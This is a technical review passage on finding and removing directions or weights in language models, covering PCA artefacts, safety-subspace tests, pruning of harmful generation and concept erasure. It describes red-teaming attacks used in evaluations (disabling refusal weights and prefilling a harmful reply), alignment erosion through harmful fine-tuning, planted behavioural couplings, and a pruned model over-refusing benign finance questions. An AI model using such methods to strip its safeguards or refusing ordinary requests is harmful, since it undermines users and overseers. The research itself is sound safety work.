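In other networks, the leading components do carry the computation. In *From Neurons to Neutrons*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) trained small networks to predict properties of atomic nuclei, such as binding energy, from the numbers of protons and neutrons. When they set all but the first few principal components of the activations to zero, a relatively small number of components was enough to recover most of the accuracy. In both studies, the researchers had to intervene on the network to learn what a component did, because they could not infer this from its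 variance.

### The mean, position, length and false waves

Centring is meant to stop the average activation from dominating the first component, but it only shifts the activations and leaves their variance along every direction unchanged. In the example where one token in a hundred has a value of 100 along the first direction and the rest have 0, the mean is 1. Centring changes these values to 99 and −1, and the variance stays at 99. Delisle and Tan centred the activations in layer 12 of Pythia-1.4B and found that the first component still had a cosine similarity of 0.949 with the mean they had subtracted. This is a reason to remove the mean *direction* as well, as ProFS does from its data and CIR does from its updates.

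Position can dominate in the same way. *Suppressing Non-Semantic Noise in Masked Image Modeling Representations* (Hjelkrem-Tan, Aasan and colleagues, 2026) examines vision models that learn by filling in hidden patches of an image. Their leading components separated left from right and top from bottom, whatever the picture showed. The researchers identified these components by running the models on both real photographs and synthetic noise images. A component that responds in the same places to both cannot be encoding the photograph's content. Two comparison models trained without hidden patches, DINO and DeiT3, lacked these strong positional components.

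Hjelkrem-Tan and colleagues then damped the components that responded most similarly to photographs and noise. This made the models better at separating objects from backgrounds, without further training. Someone editing a language model could make a similar comparison using random tokens in place of noise.

The leading principal component can track a superficial property of the text, such as word length. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, looked for consistent directions between related words in Gemma-2-2B. If one direction maps countries to capitals, the step from "Austria" to "Vienna" should be parallel to the step from "Switzerland" to "Bern". In the layer 0 activations, the steps were far from parallel, because the first principal component mainly tracked word length and "Switzerland" is much longer than the other three words. The steps became much closer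 to parallel after the researchers projected out distracting directions with linear discriminant analysis, which uses labels to find directions that vary a lot between groups and little within them. Some of the distracting directions had no clear linguistic interpretation, so someone editing a model cannot always recognise one by inspecting it.

PCA can also produce patterns that come from the method itself. Suppose we measure a quantity at four points around a ring, and the covariance between two points depends only on how far apart they are: 1 for a point with itself, 0.6 for neighbours and 0.3 for opposite points. The principal components are then (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, 0, −1, 0), (0, 1, 0, −1) and (1, −1, 1, −1), up to scaling, with variances of 2.5, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.1. These are waves of increasing frequency, and any other covariances with the same symmetry would give the same four waves, even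 if no individual measurement oscillated.

*Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Park, 2024) derives the general link between principal components and Fourier waves for systems that look statistically the same at every location. Kitouni and colleagues discuss a 2023 study by Shinn, which found that noise, smoothness over time or space, and small shifts between observations can all create these waves, called "phantom oscillations". The usual sign is a series of components with different frequencies, the slowest of which explains the most variance. Kitouni and colleagues argue that their own components were different because they separated even from odd numbers of protons. In a commentary on Shinn's work, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) warn that dimensionality reduction optimises a particular statistic,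 which need not match the most intuitive explanation. An editor should therefore not take a component's smooth rise and fall along a text as evidence of a behaviour.

### A worked example with matched pairs

Suppose each activation has two relevant parts. Along a direction b, the unwanted behaviour shifts it by +1 when present and −1 when absent. Along a perpendicular direction n, a nuisance such as text length varies with a standard deviation of 10:

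x = s b + u n, with s = ±1 and u of variance 100.

If the editor pools equal numbers of examples with and without the behaviour, the variance is 1 along the behaviour direction b and 100 along the nuisance direction n. The first principal component is therefore n, which accounts for 99% of the total variance. Projecting it out removes the nuisance and leaves the behaviour unchanged.

Now suppose the editor has pairs of texts with the same nuisance value, where only one text in each pair shows the behaviour. Subtracting gives

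x⁺ − x⁻ = 2b

for every pair, so an SVD of the differences finds b immediately. It must be an SVD without centring. Every difference is identical, so subtracting the average difference would leave only zeros.

If the pairs are badly matched, the two nuisance values u⁺ and u⁻ are unrelated, and the difference is 2b + (u⁺ − u⁻)n. Subtraction doubles the variance along n to 100 + 100 = 200, while the squared length along b is only 4. The leading direction is n again, with 98% of the total.

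For partly matched pairs, the variance along n is 200(1 − r), where r is the correlation between the nuisance values of the two texts. This variance drops below 4 only when r exceeds 0.98, so pairs that look similar to a reader may still not be similar enough. A lower correlation is enough when the nuisance is weaker or the behaviour shifts the activation further.

Collecting more badly matched pairs does not help the SVD find b, because the variance along n stays at 200. It does help an editor who averages the differences instead. With 5,000 pairs, the average has a length of 2 along b and an error of about √(200/5,000) = 0.2 along n. Positive and negative nuisance differences cancel in the average but not in PCA, which squares them.

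Unlike the SVD, averaging relies on correct labels. It also removes only nuisances that are equally common in both groups of texts. If the texts that show the behaviour are longer on average, the difference in length remains in the result.

### How PCA compares with other ways of finding directions

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compared such methods on 500 concepts in two Gemma-2 models, with 144 training texts per concept. In the detection test, each method scored new texts for the presence of the concept. The test used AUROC, the probability that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. In the steering test, the researchers added the direction to the model's activations, and a language model rated the answers from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent.

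| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between class averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear classifier (probe) | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| PCA on randomly paired differences | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |

Wu and colleagues centred the activations from texts that contain the concept and took the first principal component. It detected the concept better than chance but far worse than the difference in means did. In the worked example, this procedure could never find b, because all texts that contain the concept have the same value along b. Real texts express a concept more strongly at some tokens than others, which gives PCA some variation to pick up. Running PCA on all the texts, including those without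 the concept, made no significant difference.

Random pairing helped only a little, which also fits the example. Differences between randomly chosen activations have twice the covariance of the pooled data, so they have the same principal components. The benchmark version also scaled each difference to length one, which limits the influence of extreme tokens and may explain the small improvement.

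PCA was slightly better than the probe at steering, even though the probe was nearly perfect at detection. So a direction that detects a concept does not necessarily control it. The steering scores are only indirect evidence about the edits in this report, because steering adds a direction, whereas projection removes one.

A later study strengthened the case for sparse autoencoders but not for PCA. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched autoencoder features to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept up to 50 of the best matches from each forum. These features steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA fine-tuning had in the original benchmark, though less well overall than prompting. Some of the gain may come from easier concepts, since prompting also scored higher with the new labels. Jørgensen and Hansen also describe feature steering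 as a form of controlled damage to the model.

PCA does better when the task is to locate a variable inside a model. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, tests this task by replacing part of the activation from one input with the same part from another. For example, as the model computes 17 + 25, researchers insert the features thought to represent "carry the one" from 30 + 47, where nothing is carried. If the features are right, the answer changes from 42 to 32.

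*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) lists results for later entries alongside the standard methods. In the four settings with scores for both PCA and autoencoder features, PCA averaged 57%, 52%, 65% and 53% across layers, while autoencoder features averaged 73%, 51%, 80% and 58%. At the best layer, PCA matched or beat autoencoder features, scoring 96%, 81%, 99% and 74% against 90%, 65%, 99% and 65%. These tests let researchers choose which components to exchange, so the useful ones need not include the leading one. PCA can apparently supply good components even where the first is the wrong one to edit. Barez and colleagues conclude that PCA still generally lags behind simple methods that use labels.

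PCA's components are always perpendicular, but a model's features may not be, and choosing a different component cannot fix this mismatch. Suppose two independent features of equal variance lie along (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). The first principal component is halfway between them, at about (0.95, 0.32), and the second is perpendicular to it. Neither matches a feature, so projecting out either one removes part of both features.

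### Remedies and their limits

The simplest defence against massive activations is to leave out the tokens that carry them. Delisle and Tan recalculated the components without the first token of each text. The first component's share of variance fell from 96.7% to 3.9% in GPT-2 and from 96.6% to 2.9% in Llama-3.1-8B. But it fell only from 92.4% to 88.2% in Pythia-160M and from 99.9% to 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B, where other tokens also carry massive activations. In Gemma-2-2B, excluding the first token left the share at 66.7%, while excluding all special tokens, such as the marker for the start of a text, reduced it to 14.9%. The result can also depend on whether the editor includes a start marker. When Llama received none, excluding the first token left the share at 91.3%.

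Filtering tokens by vector length is more reliable because it does not require knowing where the extreme tokens are. In layer 7 of Qwen3-8B-Base, dropping the 0.8% of tokens whose vectors were more than five times the median length reduced the first component's share from 99.7% to 2.9%.

But the dropped tokens still pass through the edited model. Delisle and Tan trained a sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 on filtered activations, then replaced the model's activations with its reconstructions at every token. The loss was 5.32, compared with 4.11 for an autoencoder trained on unfiltered activations. An editor who filters the data should also check what the edit does to the dropped tokens.

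Another remedy is *whitening*, which divides the activations by their standard deviation along each principal component. This stops one direction from dominating, but it also removes PCA's ranking. In the worked example, b and n both end up with variance 1. Whitening is therefore useful only with another criterion, such as labels. Linear discriminant analysis uses both whitening and labels by dividing the difference between the class averages by the variance within the classes. With unit noise added to every direction in the example, the average of 5,000 badly matched differences has 2 units along b and about 0.2 along n. The within-class variances are 1 along b and 101 along n, so division leaves 2 units along b and about 0.002 along n.

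However, the division in whitening enlarges whatever lies along directions of very low variance, including noise. Delisle and Tan limited this by adding a small constant to every variance. In Qwen-2.5-7B, whitening reduced their autoencoder's error outside the first component by 39.4%, but its total error rose to 2.4 times the original.

An editor can also repeat the analysis on different samples of text and check that it finds the same directions. If two components have nearly equal variance, a small change in the sample can rotate them within the plane they span, so comparing the planes is better than comparing the individual vectors. For methods that start from random weights, such as sparse autoencoders, the editor should also vary the random seed.

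Delisle and Tan ranked the features of a GPT-2 autoencoder by how much the loss rose when they deleted each one. On average, 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in a second autoencoder trained with another seed. Each autoencoder had rebuilt the dominant component from its own arbitrary set of features. When they removed that component from the training data and added it back afterwards, 73% to 99.5% of the top 50 features recurred in the seven affected models.

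The researchers tested whether patching five features could switch a model's choice between "is" and "are". In Pythia-1.4B, features from the original ranking never did. After the researchers excluded features aligned with the first component, the success rate rose to 31.9%.

However, a direction can be stable across samples without being meaningful. The massive-activation component, for example, is among the most reproducible directions in a model but carries almost no content. A direction that differs between samples is a poor basis for an edit, but even a stable one has to pass a behavioural test with a random direction as the control.

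## What happens when a behaviour shares its directions with useful abilities?

Even when an edit removes the right direction, it can damage a useful ability that depends on the same direction. Some sharing is unavoidable if a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives the simple example of three independent concepts in a plane, where their directions cannot all be perpendicular to each other. If the directions are 60 degrees apart, projecting out one also removes a quarter of the squared length of each of the other two. Studies of real models have found different amounts of sharing between harmful behaviour and useful abilities.

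### Testing for a safety subspace

Some defences against harmful fine-tuning assume that safety training changes a model's weights along directions of its own. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues tested this assumption on five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025). For each model, they subtracted the base weights from those of the aligned version, which its developer had trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They ran an SVD on the difference for each weight matrix and took the top k left singular vectors as the candidate safety subspace. They then fine-tuned the aligned model on new data and split the resulting weight change into parts inside and outside the subspace.

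They set k to 1%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 99% of the available directions and compared the results with two random controls. One control used k singular vectors chosen at random from the same SVD, and the other used the top singular vectors of a random matrix.

In the first experiment, they fine-tuned one copy of each model on 20,000 maths problems and another on 4,000 harmful answers, and kept only the part of the change inside the subspace. They measured maths accuracy on GSM8K and had a language model rate the harmfulness of replies from 1 to 5. The table gives the results for keeping half the directions. Each cell lists four scores, in order: before fine-tuning, with the top half kept, with a random half of the singular vectors kept, and with the whole change kept.

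| Model | Maths accuracy (%) | Harmfulness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 47 / 55 / 53 / 61 | 1.55 / 1.92 / 1.78 / 2.09 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 61 / 65 / 64 / 72 | 1.47 / 1.81 / 1.62 / 2.16 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 74 / 76 / 74 / 81 | 1.30 / 1.66 / 1.53 / 2.12 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13 / 25 / 23 / 36 | 2.80 / 3.51 / 3.37 / 4.07 |
| Llama 2 7B | 20 / 26 / 25 / 30 | 1.74 / 2.61 / 2.09 / 3.41 |

The top half of the directions held no more of the weight change than a random half, but it had a larger effect on behaviour. Averaged over the five models, the top half preserved 54% of the increase in harmfulness and 47% of the gain in maths, while the random half preserved 32% and 33%. The top half preserved slightly more of the harmfulness increase than of the maths gain, but the maths gains are too small for this difference to mean much.

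The second experiment is closer to what an editor would want to do. Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned the models on a mixture of 80% maths problems and 20% harmful answers, then removed the part of the change inside the candidate subspace. Removing the entire change would restore the aligned model, so harmfulness and maths accuracy must both fall eventually. With a safety subspace, harmfulness would fall first, but the two fell together. Removing the top directions reduced harmfulness about as fast as removing random ones and lowered maths accuracy more, so random removal was the better edit. The paper presents these results mainly as graphs, so the size of the difference is hard to state.

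In two of the Qwen models, MMLU scores changed by no more than about a point, so the projection had not damaged the models generally. These models refused only 3–6% of benign requests, so they had not become safer by refusing everything. Restricting the projection to single layers of the smallest Qwen model did not separate harmfulness from maths either.

### Directions of general sensitivity

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the top directions mark *general sensitivity*, meaning that a weight change along them has a large effect on behaviour regardless of what the model is trained on. Suppose a unit change along direction s affects behaviour ten times as much as a unit change along direction r. If training on maths problems and training on harmful answers each move the weights one unit along both directions, deleting s removes 10/11 of both effects.

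This explanation fits the first experiment well but the second only partly. If the top directions were sensitive for every behaviour, removing them should have reduced harmfulness faster than random removal did, just as it reduced maths accuracy faster.

The researchers also compared whole subspaces. They measured overlap as the average squared length of unit vectors from the smaller subspace after projection onto the larger one, so it is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 when one contains the other. The maths change and the harmful change overlapped most. If safety had its own subspace, the largest overlap should have been between the alignment change and the harmful change, because they push safety in opposite directions. However, the maths and harmful changes started from the same model and used the same training settings, which could account for some of their similarity.

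By the same measure, activations on harmful prompts overlapped heavily with activations on maths problems. This is weak evidence against separability. In the earlier worked example with a behaviour direction b and a nuisance direction n, texts with and without the behaviour span the same plane, so their overlap is 1, but the component along b separates them perfectly. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that a direction can control refusal in a particular model. They dispute the stronger claim that safety has its own subspace, which survives further training and which an editor can change without affecting other abilities.

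The study's main limitation is how it chose the candidate directions. Alignment training also teaches a model to follow instructions and write helpful answers, so the largest weight changes may not be related to safety. The researchers tried to isolate safety by training two base models only on safe answers, but this did not work very well. It reduced Llama 2 7B's harmfulness score from 4.27 to 3.54, while the developer's alignment training reduced it to 1.74.

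The study also tested widely spaced ranks. In a matrix with 4,096 directions, the smallest setting covers 40 and the next covers 1,024, whereas ProFS deletes between two and ten. More importantly, the study did not test directions found from matched pairs of texts, as in ProFS, or a filter on the gradient of a forget set, as in RepSelect. Its results are evidence against treating the top directions of an alignment update as a safety subspace, but they have little bearing on those two approaches.

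### Pruning harmful generation

A study that looked for individual weights instead of directions found much clearer separation. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, scored every weight w by

w × ∂L/∂w,

where L is the loss on harmful answers. To first order, setting w to zero changes the loss by minus this amount, so a strongly negative score means that the weight helps the model produce those answers. They selected the weights with the most negative scores, excluded any that also mattered for ordinary instructions, and set the rest to zero. This removed only 0.0005–0.001% of the parameters, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion.

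They then tried to force harmful answers out of the pruned models. In one of the strongest attacks, they disabled the weights that support refusal and began the model's reply with the opening of a harmful answer. Without pruning, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.79 for harmfulness under this attack, on a scale from 0 to 1. Pruning could reduce the score by 82% while lowering accuracy on trivia questions (TriviaQA) by at most five points. Allowing a ten-point loss raised the reduction to 97%.

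The random control makes this result more convincing. When the researchers pruned the same number of randomly chosen weights of similar size from the same matrices, harmfulness hardly changed. In the safety-subspaces study, by contrast, random removal reduced harmfulness as effectively as targeted removal did. The pruning method also does not produce this separation for every target. When Orgad and colleagues pruned the weights that supported factual recall, harmful generation declined roughly in proportion, so they could not isolate factual knowledge this way.

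Harmful generation also partly overlapped with useful abilities. After pruning, Llama refused 70.1% of benign questions about personal finance, up from 2.3%. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct still answered nearly all of them, but it apologised first in 73.0% of its replies. Standard benchmarks showed little of this damage.

### Separate weights do not mean separate abilities

Orgad and colleagues also looked for the weights behind three related abilities: refusing harmful requests, explaining why a request is harmful, and detecting harmful requests. They compared the sets of weights by the Jaccard index, which is the number of weights two sets share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The index was below 0.033 for every pair of the four abilities. Two sets of 1,000 weights that share 64 have an index of about 0.033.

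The overlap is small but can still be far greater than chance. If each set contains 0.001% of a model's weights, two random sets would have an expected index of about 0.000005. The 0.033 limit applies only to the four harm-related abilities. In a separate comparison, the weights for harmful generation had almost no overlap with those for trivia questions.

Pruning one ability nevertheless affected the others:

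- Pruning harmful generation made Llama label 32% of benign requests as harmful, up from 2%.
- Pruning refusal lowered the quality of Llama's explanations from 4.6 to 3.0 out of 5.
- Pruning explanation raised Qwen's harmfulness from 0.17 to 0.51 when the researchers started its reply for it.

One ability can depend on another without sharing any weights with it. For example, if one set of weights detects danger and another uses the result to determine whether the model refuses, damaging the first set will also change refusals. Both behaviours therefore need to be tested even when their weights overlap little.

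Harm detection was the hardest ability to remove. As the researchers pruned more of Llama's detection weights, its harm detection, trivia accuracy and coherence declined together and then collapsed. They found no setting that removed detection alone. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct they eliminated it, and trivia accuracy fell only from 69% to 66%, but average accuracy on a set of language and reasoning tests fell from 66% to 51%. The pruned model answered "no" whenever asked whether a request was harmful, and some of the reasoning tests also use yes-or-no questions, so the edit may have partly disabled the answer "yes".

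### Perpendicular directions can still trigger each other

An experiment on *behavioural couplings*, in which training a model to show one behaviour brings out another, shows that perpendicular directions are not enough to let an editor change two features independently. They are commonly assumed to be necessary, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) states this assumption explicitly.

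Hahm, Jin and colleagues deliberately created such relationships in *Behavioral Couplings* (2026). They trained models on 1,000 documents about a fictional character with two unrelated behaviours. One character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages people from having friends. Training on the Ducky documents alone produced little of either behaviour. But when they then fine-tuned the models only to explain science in Ducky's style, the models also began to discourage friendships. Across three characters and two models, the character's other behaviour appeared in 23–93% of answers to relevant questions. It never appeared in models given the same fine-tuning without the documents.

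The researchers then replaced the fine-tuning with steering. In Qwen3.5-9B, they computed a direction for each behaviour from the difference between average activations on responses with and without it. Adding the first behaviour's direction to the activations also brought out the second behaviour. Overlap between the two directions could explain this, so the researchers projected the second direction out of the first and repeated the steering.

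| Character | Second behaviour, original direction | Second behaviour, after projection |
|---|---|---|
| Acaciawl (prefers owls; prefers acacia trees) | 60% | 70% |
| Quanquer (studies quantum mechanics; wants to conquer humanity) | 90% | 80% |
| Ducky (explains like a rubber duck; discourages friendships) | 70% | 60% |

The percentages are the highest rates across many layers and steering strengths. Each is probably based on ten questions, so a ten-point difference is likely to be a single answer. Even so, the projection clearly did not prevent the coupling.

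One possible explanation is that later layers reintroduce the direction that projection removed from the steering vector. Suppose that t and u are perpendicular unit vectors for the two behaviours, and that a later layer multiplies the activation by I + 0.5utᵀ. Adding 4t before this layer adds 4t + 2u after it, even though the steering vector had no component along u. An editor could try projecting u out after every later layer as well, but Hahm and colleagues cleaned the steering vector only at the layer where they added it.

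An editor can still remove the second behaviour in a coupling. When Hahm and colleagues used NPO to unlearn it before the final fine-tuning, it appeared in 0% of answers, and the models still learned the first behaviour. This works only if the editor already knows what to remove. Couplings can also form chains. After the researchers added documents about another character who discourages friendships and recommends whisky, fine-tuning on the rubber-duck style led the model to recommend whisky in 64% of answers, although no document linked that style to whisky.

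### Some abilities are harder to isolate

In *SCALPEL*, Fu, Duan and Cai (2026) tested a wider range of abilities by trying to remove 24 of them, one at a time, from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Instead of using SVD, their method trains a small LoRA adapter to make wrong answers as probable as correct ones, with a penalty for any effect on general text. The original model had a perplexity of 11.1 and an average score of 49.7% across all 24 abilities.

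| Ability removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Perplexity after | Average score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 100% | 0% | 11.1 | 51.6% |
| Moral reasoning | 94.4% | 19.4% | 11.2 | 48.0% |
| Common sense | 94.9% | 56.4% | 12.4 | 37.9% |
| Reading comprehension | 62.1% | 24.1% | 17.2 | 42.6% |
| Language generation | 100% | 77.8% | 50.6 | 41.5% |
| Spatial reasoning | 72.5% | 75.0% | 11.0 | 51.9% |

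Maths seems to separate perfectly from other abilities, but trying to remove language generation more than quadrupled perplexity and left most of the ability in place. Fu and colleagues suggest that abilities involving a lot of writing rely on broad, shared parts of the network. The spatial reasoning edit had no side effects but also failed to remove the ability, so a harmless edit is not always a selective one.

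The edited model may still have been able to do maths despite its 0% accuracy. Accuracy here is the share of questions on which the model assigns a higher probability to the correct answer than to one particular wrong answer. A model that could not tell the two apart would score about 50%, so a score of 0% suggests that the edit reversed the model's preferences instead of erasing its knowledge. The average score comes from a separate test of 24 abilities, including maths, in which the model writes its own answers. A complete loss of maths could have lowered that average by up to four points, but the average rose by two.

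The test sets contained only about 20 to 40 questions for each ability, so small differences between abilities are not reliable. The difference between maths and language generation is too large to come from sampling alone, but simple maths questions may be easier to disrupt than open-ended writing.

### Which conditions favour separation?

How an editor searches for the target behaviour probably matters most. The safety-subspaces study took its directions from a single weight change that mixed safety with other abilities. Orgad and colleagues scored weights separately for harmful and benign behaviour and removed only those that mattered for harmful behaviour. Experiments by Sun and colleagues also support measuring the abilities to be preserved as well as the target. Supervised fine-tuning alone raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on StrongREJECT, a test of responses to harmful requests,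 from 44.8% to 90.5%, but lowered its IFEval score from 64.3% to 57.3%. With the helpfulness and truthfulness gradients projected out, the StrongREJECT score still reached 87.4% and the IFEval score stayed at 63.0%. Ponkshe and colleagues had found no separate safety subspace in the same model, but they were trying to remove harm rather than add safety, so comparing the two studies does not isolate the effect of the search method.

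The model's training seems to matter too. When pruning was limited to a loss of five points on trivia questions, it reduced harmfulness by 92% in the aligned Llama-3.1-8B but by only 48% in its base version. Orgad and colleagues followed the change through published intermediate versions of OLMo-3-7B. With refusal disabled and a ten-point loss allowed, pruning reduced harmfulness by 39% after supervised fine-tuning and by 94% after DPO. DPO may have made harmfulness easier to remove, but the later version had also had more training of every kind. Ponkshe and colleagues aligned Llama 3.2 1B with DPO and still found no separate subspace, so DPO does not guarantee separation in a small model, at least by their method.

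Size could explain part of that disagreement. In the pruning study, harmful generation could not be separated from other abilities in Qwen2.5 at 1.5 billion parameters. At 7 billion it could be separated, but with significant damage to those abilities, and it was most separable at 14 and 32 billion. The largest models in the safety-subspaces study had 7 billion parameters. Larger models also have more directions available, but no experiment shows that this is why harmful generation is easier to separate in them.

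The form of fine-tuning may also matter. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) compared the directions of safety updates with the main directions of the model's existing weights. Their greatest similarity was typically below 0.1 with LoRA and above 0.4 with full fine-tuning, the method Ponkshe and colleagues used. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.016, so a low value does not show that an update's directions are specific to safety. It also does not directly measure overlap with the directions that other abilities need.

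There is therefore strong evidence that pruning can greatly reduce harmful generation in several aligned models with 8 to 32 billion parameters while preserving most benchmark scores. The evidence on why this works is much weaker, because no study varied the search method, the training and the model size independently. The most useful next test of projection would apply matched-pair directions and a filtered forget gradient to the five models from the safety-subspaces study, with the same random controls.

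## Does projecting a direction out remove the information?

A projection has no inverse, so it destroys any information that an activation encodes only along the removed direction. But activations often encode the same fact along several directions, and the projection leaves the information along the others. A model can therefore stop showing a behaviour, or fail a test of some knowledge, while its activations still contain the information.

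### Frozen and retrained probes

Researchers look for leftover information with a *linear probe*, a classifier that predicts a property of the text from a weighted sum of an activation's coordinates. They can train the probe on unedited activations and apply it to edited ones (a *frozen* probe), or train it on the edited activations (a *retrained* probe).

Suppose French text produces activations near (3, 1) and English text near (−3, −1), and a probe tells them apart by the first coordinate. Projecting out (1, 0) leaves activations near (0, 1) and (0, −1). The original probe, kept frozen, now gives both languages the same score, but a probe retrained on the edited activations can use the second coordinate and make no mistakes. The frozen probe's failure shows only that the edit removed what that probe relied on. Damping a direction, which shrinks it instead of removing it, cannot hide the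 information from a retrained probe, because if the edit halves a coordinate, the new probe can double its weight on that coordinate.

Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used both probes to test whether projection removes the language of a text. They recorded activations on 7,500 maths problems in English and ten other languages, and built language subspaces in two ways. One method averages the activations for each language and takes the directions along which the averages differ. The other subtracts from each activation the average over all translations of the same problem, rescales the results to equal length and runs PCA on them. For comparison, they used random directions and ordinary PCA without language labels.

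They then projected ten directions out of one layer's activations on MGSM, a separate set of 250 school-level problems in the same eleven languages. The table gives the frozen probe's accuracy at identifying the language. Guessing would score about 9%.

| Model | Language averages | Translation differences | PCA without labels | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.7% | 44.1% | 36.4% | 100% |
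| Qwen3-8B | 24.3% | 29.6% | 18.6% | 100% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 94.6% | 92.5% | 99.2% | 100% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 33.7% | 49.4% | 29.1% | 100% |

Retrained probes scored at least 99.7% in every setting. The frozen probe is also a poor test of whether the editor has found the right directions, because in three of the four models, PCA without labels disrupted it about as much as the language subspaces did.

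### Better answers in the wrong language

An earlier study had proposed that language-specific variation interferes with reasoning in the middle layers, so weakening it there and strengthening it near the output should help a model solve problems in other languages. Punglia and colleagues tried 37 versions of this edit on Qwen2.5-7B. The most accurate version raised accuracy from 62.8% to 65.8% but lowered the share of answers in the problem's language from 99.8% to 80.6%. The share of answers that were both correct and in the right language fell from 62.6% to 53.8%.

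Three of the 37 versions improved this joint score. The best one removed a single direction and gained 1.6 points, but the researchers selected it using the same problems they scored it on.

Changing the prompt, without editing any activations, produced a similar pattern. When GLM-Z1 received each question in its original language but worked examples and an answer cue in English, its accuracy rose by 6.5 points and the share of answers in the right language fell by 77 points. The gain from the edit may likewise come from switching to a language in which the model reasons more easily.

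### From debiasing to exact conditions

*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) found that word embeddings still contained gender information after Bolukbasi and colleagues debiased them by projecting out one gender component. The test used the 500 words most biased toward each gender in the original embeddings. Words that have a gender by definition, such as "mother", were excluded. A clustering algorithm then split the words into two groups by distance alone. The groups matched the original bias for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the edit.

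The projection had made "nurse" equally close to "he" and "she", but "nurse" was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". The clustering algorithm found this bias using only a flat boundary between two clusters, as a linear probe would. A nonlinear classifier that Gonen and Goldberg trained on 1,000 words predicted the original bias of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy.

*LEACE* (2023) proves that a concept is hidden from linear probes exactly when every class has the same average activation. The activations then *linearly guard* the class label, meaning that no linear predictor can achieve a lower expected loss than one that always gives the same answer. This holds for every convex loss, including the one that logistic regression minimises.

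For a convex loss, replacing each activation with its class average never raises a linear predictor's expected loss. If all the classes have the same average, the predictor's output becomes constant after this replacement, so no linear predictor can beat the best constant. Conversely, if the averages differ, logistic regression can use the difference.

For two classes, let δ be the difference between the class averages. A linear edit P achieves the guarantee exactly when Pδ = 0. Projecting out principal components V leaves a difference of (I − VVᵀ)δ, which is zero only if δ lies in the span of those components. PCA ranks directions by variance, so it doesn't ensure this. In the earlier example with a behaviour direction b and a nuisance direction n, the first component was n, and removing it leaves the class averages 2 units apart along b, as before.

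Projecting out δ itself does meet the condition. This is the single projection from group means in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*. The LEACE edit meets the same condition while changing the activations as little as possible on average. If μ is the overall average and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the edit for two classes is

x′ = x − δ · (δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ).

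LEACE subtracts a multiple of δ, as an orthogonal projection does, but it uses the correlations between coordinates to choose the multiple. Suppose the class averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the two coordinates have variances of 3 and 1 and a covariance of 1. An orthogonal projection turns the activation (2, 1) into (0, 1). LEACE replaces the first coordinate with the value predicted from the second, which gives (1, 1). Both edits move the two class averages to (0, 0), but the mean squared change is 3 for the orthogonal projection and 2 for LEACE. LEACE is an *oblique* projection, meaning that the subspace it projects onto need not be perpendicular to the direction it removes.

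Erasing a concept with two classes requires removing at most one direction, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out, and erasing a concept with k classes requires removing at most k − 1. LEACE removed 17 directions to erase information about 18 parts of speech from the language model BERT. Twenty rounds of iterative null-space projection removed 360 directions and still left some of that information readable.

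The same count helps explain the language results. Eleven language averages differ along at most ten directions, and the first method in the table removed ten. After that edit, the averages must coincide on the problems used to find the directions, so a linear probe trained on those activations could not have learned to identify the language. The retrained probes were trained on MGSM activations, where the language averages evidently differed along other directions too. Removing all the language information a linear probe could use from one set of texts can therefore leave some in another.

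Punglia and colleagues also tried an oblique edit modelled on LEACE. They note that the edit keeps LEACE's guarantee if it removes the full span of the language averages, but not if it removes principal components instead.

### What perfect linear erasure leaves behind

Even on the original data, a linear score can still distinguish classes with equal averages. Suppose nine examples of class A score −1 and one scores 9, while nine examples of class B score 1 and one scores −9. Both classes average zero, so the guarantee holds, yet a threshold at zero classifies 18 of the 20 examples correctly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes the same point about AUROC, which depends on how examples rank rather than on a predictor's expected loss.

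The averages can also match overall but differ within a subgroup. In one test, *LEACE* removed gender from BERT's representations of short biographies and measured the gap in how well a classifier recognised men's and women's professions. The gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but rose to 0.158 when the classifier was refitted on the edited representations, so about two-thirds of the improvement disappeared. The edit made the averages for men and women equal across all the biographies, but they could still differ among nurses or among surgeons.

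Hiding information from nonlinear probes is harder. If one class has activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the other has (1, −1) and (−1, 1), both averages are zero, but the product of the two coordinates always identifies the class. A transformer's MLPs are nonlinear, so later layers may be able to use information that no linear probe can find. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical edit can hide a concept from every nonlinear probe without damaging other information, unless the editor knows in detail how the data was generated.

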